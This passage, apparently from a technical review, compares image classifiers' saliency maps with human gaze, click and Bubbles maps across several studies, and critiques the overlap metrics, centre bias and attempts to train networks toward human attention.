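Dropping negative values removes the evidence against a class, a kind of information that gaze heat maps don't contain. In this study it affected only one kind of map, because the other methods never produce negative values. The last two steps have the same drawbacks as rescaling each map for display. Resizing discards little but makes the maps smoother. The convolutional network's maps had 14 by 14 cells and the transformer's had 28 by 28, so neither could match gaze in finer detail than those grids allowed.

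After these steps, each map is a distribution of brightness over the picture. One way to compare two distributions, *P* and *Q*, is the Jensen–Shannon similarity, called "overlap" below. If *M* is the average of the two maps,

overlap = 1 − ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) − ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where the sums run over all pixels. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no bright place in common score 0. Stefani and colleagues also report the ordinary correlation between the maps. Steps 3 and 4 have no effect on the correlation, because it stays the same when a map is shifted or stretched.

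### Birds, chest X-rays and faces

Stefani and colleagues compared a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a Mamba model on three image datasets with recorded gaze. None of the models was trained on gaze data.

The studies also recorded gaze under different conditions. For the birds, 25 people with no special knowledge of birds first studied two similar species side by side, then had three seconds to classify a new photograph as one or the other. For the chest X-rays, a single radiologist read 1,083 images, knowing only that the patients had come through an emergency department. For the faces, 20 people, mostly aged 19 to 24, looked at 120 portraits for three seconds each without being given a task, whereas the networks had to choose among seven emotions.

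The table gives the correlation with gaze, and then the overlap, on pictures the networks had not trained on. The "frozen" transformer kept almost all the weights it had learned from general photographs, and only its final layer and class token adapted to the new task.

| Network and map | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Grad-CAM | 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
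| Convolutional, Score-CAM | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.35 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.63 |
| Convolutional, Ablation-CAM | 0.74 / 0.60 | 0.21 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
| Transformer, relevance map | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.16 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| Frozen transformer, relevance map | 0.57 / 0.52 | −0.04 / 0.65 | 0.28 / 0.44 |
| Mamba, relevance map | 0.13 / 0.34 | −0.01 / 0.82 | −0.11 / 0.36 |

The convolutional network's maps came closest to gaze on birds and faces. On X-rays, no map had a correlation with gaze above 0.35. The first three rows describe the same trained network, yet its correlation on X-rays ranges from 0.15 to 0.35 depending on the mapping method. Because each type of network also had its own mapping methods, the differences between the rows can't be attributed to the networks alone.

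The network's saliency maps could correlate highly with viewers' gaze maps even when the two were brightest on different features. On faces, viewers looked mostly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while the convolutional network's maps were brightest around the mouth and cheeks. The correlations were still about 0.7, probably because both maps were bright on the face and dark around it.

### High overlap with no correlation

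The Mamba network's X-ray maps had the highest overlap in the table, 0.82, but a correlation of almost exactly zero. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the maps identify the right places to look but not how much attention each place gets. An example with a picture divided into four quarters suggests a less favorable explanation.

| Map | Share of brightness in each quarter | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze |
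|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | | |
| Nearly even map | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Concentrated map | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Completely even map | 0.25 in each | 0.93 | Undefined |

The concentrated map is brightest in the half of the picture where people looked, but its overlap with the gaze map is lower than that of a map containing no information about the picture. Overlap falls when a map is more sharply peaked than the gaze, so a map that spreads its brightness everywhere can score higher.

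The same reasoning applies to the X-rays. Two uncorrelated maps can overlap this well only if both are fairly even, because unevenness in either one adds to the difference between them. A blank map has no unevenness, so it would probably have scored higher than 0.82. If the gaze and Mamba maps had both been bright in the same limited region and dark elsewhere, they would normally have had a positive correlation, even if their patterns inside that region were unrelated. Stefani and colleagues describe the visible focus of the Mamba maps as extremely localised, so most of the total brightness must lie in faint values that a reader would hardly notice.

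The published overlaps also don't fit the formula printed in the paper. Stefani and colleagues report a second measure, chi-square similarity (1 − Σ (*P* − *Q*)²/(*P* + *Q*)). For any two maps, the overlap formula gives a value at least halfway from the chi-square score to 1. The Mamba X-ray maps had a chi-square score of 0.87, so their overlap should have been at least 0.94. All the published averages fit a common variant of the formula that takes the square root of the divergence and uses natural logarithms. The software probably computed that variant, which changes the scale but should hardly affect the ranking.

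### The frozen transformer

Freezing the transformer raised its overlap with the radiologist's gaze from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered its accuracy on the X-rays from 81.3% to 73.8%. Stefani and colleagues conclude that accuracy and agreement with gaze don't rise and fall together. They also conclude that freezing may give more meaningful explanations of medical images, because it preserves features learned from a much larger set of photographs.

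The first conclusion is sound, and other rows of the table support it. The Mamba network had the highest overlap on X-rays and the lowest accuracy, 63.6%. But the test set had only 107 X-rays, so the frozen transformer's loss of accuracy amounts to eight images.

The second conclusion depends on the overlap score. Freezing slightly lowered the correlation for the X-ray maps, from 0.16 to −0.04, as would happen if the maps had only become more even. On faces, freezing lowered the overlap from 0.54 to 0.44, the correlation from 0.46 to 0.28 and the accuracy from 97.9% to 70.2%. On birds, all three fell a little.

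### Competing with the middle of the picture

The correlation of 0.74 on birds may partly reflect the fact that bird photographs usually have a bird near the middle, where viewers tend to look anyway. A blob in the centre had a correlation of 0.38 with gaze on the varied scenes of the MIT benchmark, and it might do much better on a collection where every picture has one subject. Stefani and colleagues report neither a centre-only map nor a comparison between viewers, so their results don't show how much of the agreement depends on the individual picture, or how close the maps come to the best score that could be expected. For the X-rays, a comparison between viewers was impossible because there was only one radiologist.

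For images of birds, the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.74 with both the transformer's maps and human gaze. This would be expected if gaze and both networks' maps mainly marked the bird.

An earlier study, *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues, 2021), shows how well guessing the centre of a picture can predict where people look. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 45 people viewing 420 pictures from 12 categories. Each picture appeared to the left or right of where the viewer was looking, so they had to move their eyes to see it directly. The researchers averaged the positions of the fixations in the first 150 milliseconds after the gaze entered the picture, and compared the result with the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map.

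The brightest point of one network's map could fall in only 49 places, and the other's in only 16, while human fixations could land anywhere. To compare them, Van Dyck and colleagues divided each picture into 16 equal blocks and counted how often the fixation and the brightest point fell in the same block. The match was 11.7% for ResNet18, a standard network, and 17.1% for vNet, whose units respond to areas that grow from layer to layer roughly as in the human visual system. They took the chance level to be 6.25%, or one block in 16.

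This procedure corrects for the coarse grid, but not for centre bias. The researchers report that almost all the average fixations fell in the four central blocks of the four-by-four grid, so at least one of these blocks must have held close to a quarter of the fixations. A map that marked that block in every picture would have matched people nearly 25% of the time, more often than either network. VNet's brightest points also lay mostly in the central blocks, which may be why it did better than ResNet18. The grids may also have helped vNet, because its 16 cells coincide with the blocks, while the middle cell of ResNet18's map sits on the corner where four blocks meet.

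The study does give another example of high accuracy without closer agreement with human gaze. A version of ResNet18 first trained on a much larger collection named 95.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 90.0% for the human viewers, but its maps matched their early fixations least well of the three networks.

### Gaze, pointing and drawing

Human maps of the same picture also depend on what the experimenter asks people to do. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people to sort 60 pictures into six categories three times. The first time, the researchers recorded where people looked as they chose an answer. The second time, they asked people to look deliberately at the areas most relevant to their decision. The third time, people outlined the most relevant area with a mouse.

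The pictures showed scenes with one defining object (a lighthouse or a windmill), indoor scenes (offices or dining rooms) or landscapes (deserts or wheat fields). The researchers made Grad-CAM maps from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

The table gives two scores for how closely two maps match. The first compares only the brightest 5% of each map and measures what share of that area the two have in common. This would be about 0.05 if the bright areas were placed at random. The second is the correlation between the full maps.

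| Maps compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and spontaneous gaze | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM and deliberate gaze | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM and drawing | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.52 | 0.06 / 0.55 |
| Spontaneous gaze and drawing | 0.57 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.40 |

Looking deliberately did little to improve the match between people's gaze and the Grad-CAM maps, except in indoor scenes, where it increased the overlap. Drawing improved the match much more. For every kind of picture, people's drawings correlated more strongly with the network's maps than with the same people's spontaneous gaze. With the same network and photographs, a researcher who used drawings would therefore report much better agreement than one who used eye tracking.

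The two scores also differ in how much they depend on the kind of picture. Shared area was highest for objects and lowest for landscapes, while the correlation with Grad-CAM hardly varied. In landscapes, the brightest area of the drawings overlapped Grad-CAM's barely more than a random map's would, yet the correlation was 0.55. Some people had outlined all the sand in a desert and others an arbitrary patch of it, so the top 5% of their combined drawings was not very meaningful. Müller and colleagues conclude that shared area measures agreement on the main focus, while correlation measures agreement across the whole picture. They note that neither score controls for centre bias.

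Looking at the images helps explain some of the mismatches. Viewers looked at boats near the lighthouses and at every person in an office. In one urban scene, Grad-CAM marked a car instead of the lighthouse. Even when it marked the right building, it tended to favour the lower part, while people looked at and outlined the more distinctive top. In landscapes, viewers tended to look towards the middle even when nothing was there, but Grad-CAM's maps did not favour the middle.

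All the participants did the tasks in the same order, so they had already seen each picture when they looked deliberately or drew. Müller and colleagues chose this order so that earlier viewing wouldn't affect the first recording, but it may have made the two gaze maps more alike.

### Is gaze the right reference?

Stefani and colleagues call recorded gaze a "ground truth" and describe a map's match with it as the map's fidelity. They also say that a network isn't better simply because its maps resemble human gaze. The second statement is easier to defend, because agreement with gaze measures a map's plausibility to people, not its faithfulness to how the network reached its decision.

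Comparing classifiers' maps with gaze is still useful. Gaze played no part in training these networks, so it is a reference independent of the classifier. People may also lose trust in a classifier that uses areas that make no sense to them, even if it performs well. A mismatch can also reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Müller and colleagues describe a study of skin diseases in which the network's maps marked lips, hair and fingernails instead of the diseased skin that people had selected.

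However, gaze is only an indirect record of what people use to classify an image. They can recognise the general type of a scene at a glance, before moving their eyes, and the fixations that follow may come from curiosity or from trying to remember which key to press. People also look where they expect to find something that turns out not to be there. A radiologist checking a healthy lung has good reason to look all over it, because no single spot shows that it is healthy. This may help explain why, in another result that Müller and colleagues cite, network maps matched gaze better on abnormal X-rays than on normal ones. Even a close match can be misleading, because the person and the network may both be relying on the wrong area.

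A mismatch can therefore come from the network, the mapping method or the human reference. Changing one at a time helps to show which is responsible. The three convolutional maps of the X-rays differ only in the mapping method, while the three tasks in Müller and colleagues' experiment change only the human reference. To test whether the network really ignores a place where people looked, an experimenter can hide that place and see whether the class score falls.

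### Bubbles: hiding parts of the picture from people

The same hiding experiment works on human viewers. Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, showed people faces through a mask with a few small, soft-edged windows in random positions. On each trial, the viewer made a judgement about the face, such as whether it was male or female. The program adjusted the number of windows so that viewers were right about three-quarters of the time. After many trials, the importance of a place *x* is

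*B*(*x*) = (correct trials in which *x* was visible) / (all trials in which *x* was visible)

Parts of the image that the viewer doesn't use score close to the viewer's average accuracy, and parts that help score higher. With the same set of faces, the mouth stood out when viewers judged whether a face had an expression, and both the eyes and the mouth mattered when they judged whether it was male or female.

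This is nearly the same calculation as RISE, with a person's correct answers in place of a classifier's class probability. If a viewer recognises a dog 90% of the time when its head is visible and 50% of the time when it isn't, and each place is visible in half of the trials, the head scores 0.9 and a patch of irrelevant grass scores 0.7. An experimenter can give a classifier the same masked pictures and question, then compute its map with the same formula. Brightness then has the same meaning in both maps, unlike when one map comes from gradients and the other from an eye tracker.

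Bubbles also avoids several problems with gaze. It doesn't matter where the viewer's eyes were pointing, and a boat that attracts attention without helping to identify the lighthouse isn't marked as important. But the method needs many trials, and it works best when features stay in the same place from picture to picture, as they do in aligned photographs of faces. Small windows may also change how people solve the task. Someone who would normally recognise a dog by its outline can't do so through a few holes, and may switch to details such as an eye or a patch of fur.

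### Click maps

Running thousands of masked trials for each of a million photographs would take too long, so other researchers have asked people to mark the important parts directly. Linsley and colleagues (2019), in *Learning What and Where to Attend*, did this with an online game. The player moves a mouse over the parts of an object most useful for recognising it, and the game reveals those parts to a computer partner that tries to name the object. The researchers collected nearly half a million maps this way. In a separate experiment, where people had to categorise pictures quickly, the marked parts helped them more than the parts chosen by an image saliency map.

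Like the clicks in *BubbleView*, these maps depend on what people think is important. Players may also learn to choose the parts of an image that help their computer partner instead of the parts they would use themselves.

In *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Fel and colleagues (2022) used such maps to compare people with 84 networks. As the networks became more accurate, they became less aligned with people. This result, from a much larger set of networks, fits the dissociations that van Dyck and Stefani and their colleagues found with gaze.

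Das and colleagues used a related method, reviewed by Müller and colleagues, to study networks that answer questions about pictures. People saw a blurred photograph with a question about it and rubbed areas with the mouse to sharpen them. The maps of where people rubbed agreed more with each other than with the networks' maps, but still not closely. The instructions mattered here too. Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and showed other people only the areas marked in the resulting maps. These people answered the questions most successfully with maps made by people who knew the answer but had not seen the sharp photograph.

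### Training classifiers towards gaze

If a network relies on the wrong parts of a picture, training it with human gaze maps might help. Van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022) tested a simple version of this idea in *Guiding visual attention in deep convolutional neural networks*. They blurred the parts of their training pictures that people had rarely looked at, which was 76% of the average picture, and retrained an existing network on the blurred pictures. For comparison, they trained the same network on untouched pictures and on pictures in which only the most fixated parts were blurred.

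| Training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Typical correlation of Grad-CAM with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 88.3% | 0.24 |
| Blurred where people rarely looked | 82.2% | 0.23 |
| Blurred where people looked most | 81.1% | 0.10 |

Blurring what people ignored did not bring the maps any closer to gaze, but blurring what people looked at moved the maps away from gaze, especially from faces. The second result shows that the places people fixate contain information the network would normally use, since blurring that 24% of the picture reduced accuracy slightly more than blurring the other 76%. The first result is harder to interpret because retraining replaced only the final layer and left the earlier ones frozen, so the feature maps that Grad-CAM combines had little chance to change.

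Some developers instead give the network gaze data, during training or as an extra input. Stefani and colleagues list several such networks for the chest X-rays, with accuracies from 77.6% to 83.2%. Their own convolutional network and fully trained transformer, which had no gaze data, scored 78.5% and 81.3%. On a test set of 107 X-rays, the difference between the best gaze-trained network and the transformer amounts to two X-rays.

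In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a vision transformer's attention weights to follow human maps without changing the layers that process each token's content. The human maps came from SALICON, a large collection based on mouse movements instead of eye tracking. Knights measured the network's attention using attention rollout.

As a control, the researchers trained a second copy of the network on the same human maps but paired each map with the wrong picture. This copy could still learn general habits such as centre bias, so it served the same purpose in training as a centre-only map does in scoring. The network trained with the correct maps agreed with people better than either this copy or the original network did on all five measures, and its agreement improved on every test picture. Its accuracy stayed practically the same on ordinary photographs, distorted ones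 and a set of unusual ones.

Training reliably changed what the network's maps emphasised, but mostly by small amounts. People's maps were denser on living things than on lifeless objects by 0.077. In the network's maps, this difference rose from 0.021 to 0.029 with training, closing about a seventh of the gap with people. The shuffled copy achieved half of that gain. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap in emphasis on small objects over large ones. People's maps were also more concentrated, equivalent to covering 26% less area than the original network's. Training reduced the network's area by 3%.

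Knights applied a similar procedure to a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM as the measure. The correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that transformers are uniquely suited to this training because their attention weights are separate from the layers that store information about objects. But the procedure lowered the agreement it was meant to raise, so the result is weak evidence about what convolutional networks can learn. Linsley and colleagues, and later Fel and colleagues, trained convolutional networks with click maps and improved both their accuracy and their agreement with people.

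Knights also argues that the tuned transformer is more interpretable, because the concepts psychologists use for human gaze now describe its attention maps better. This makes the maps more familiar to readers, but they can still mislead. Attention rollout leaves out the content that tokens pass on, so training can make the maps look more human without making the network's decisions depend more on the bright areas. Accuracy could have stayed the same whether or not that dependence increased. Hiding the newly bright areas of the images from both the original and the tuned network would show whether the tuned one relies on them more.
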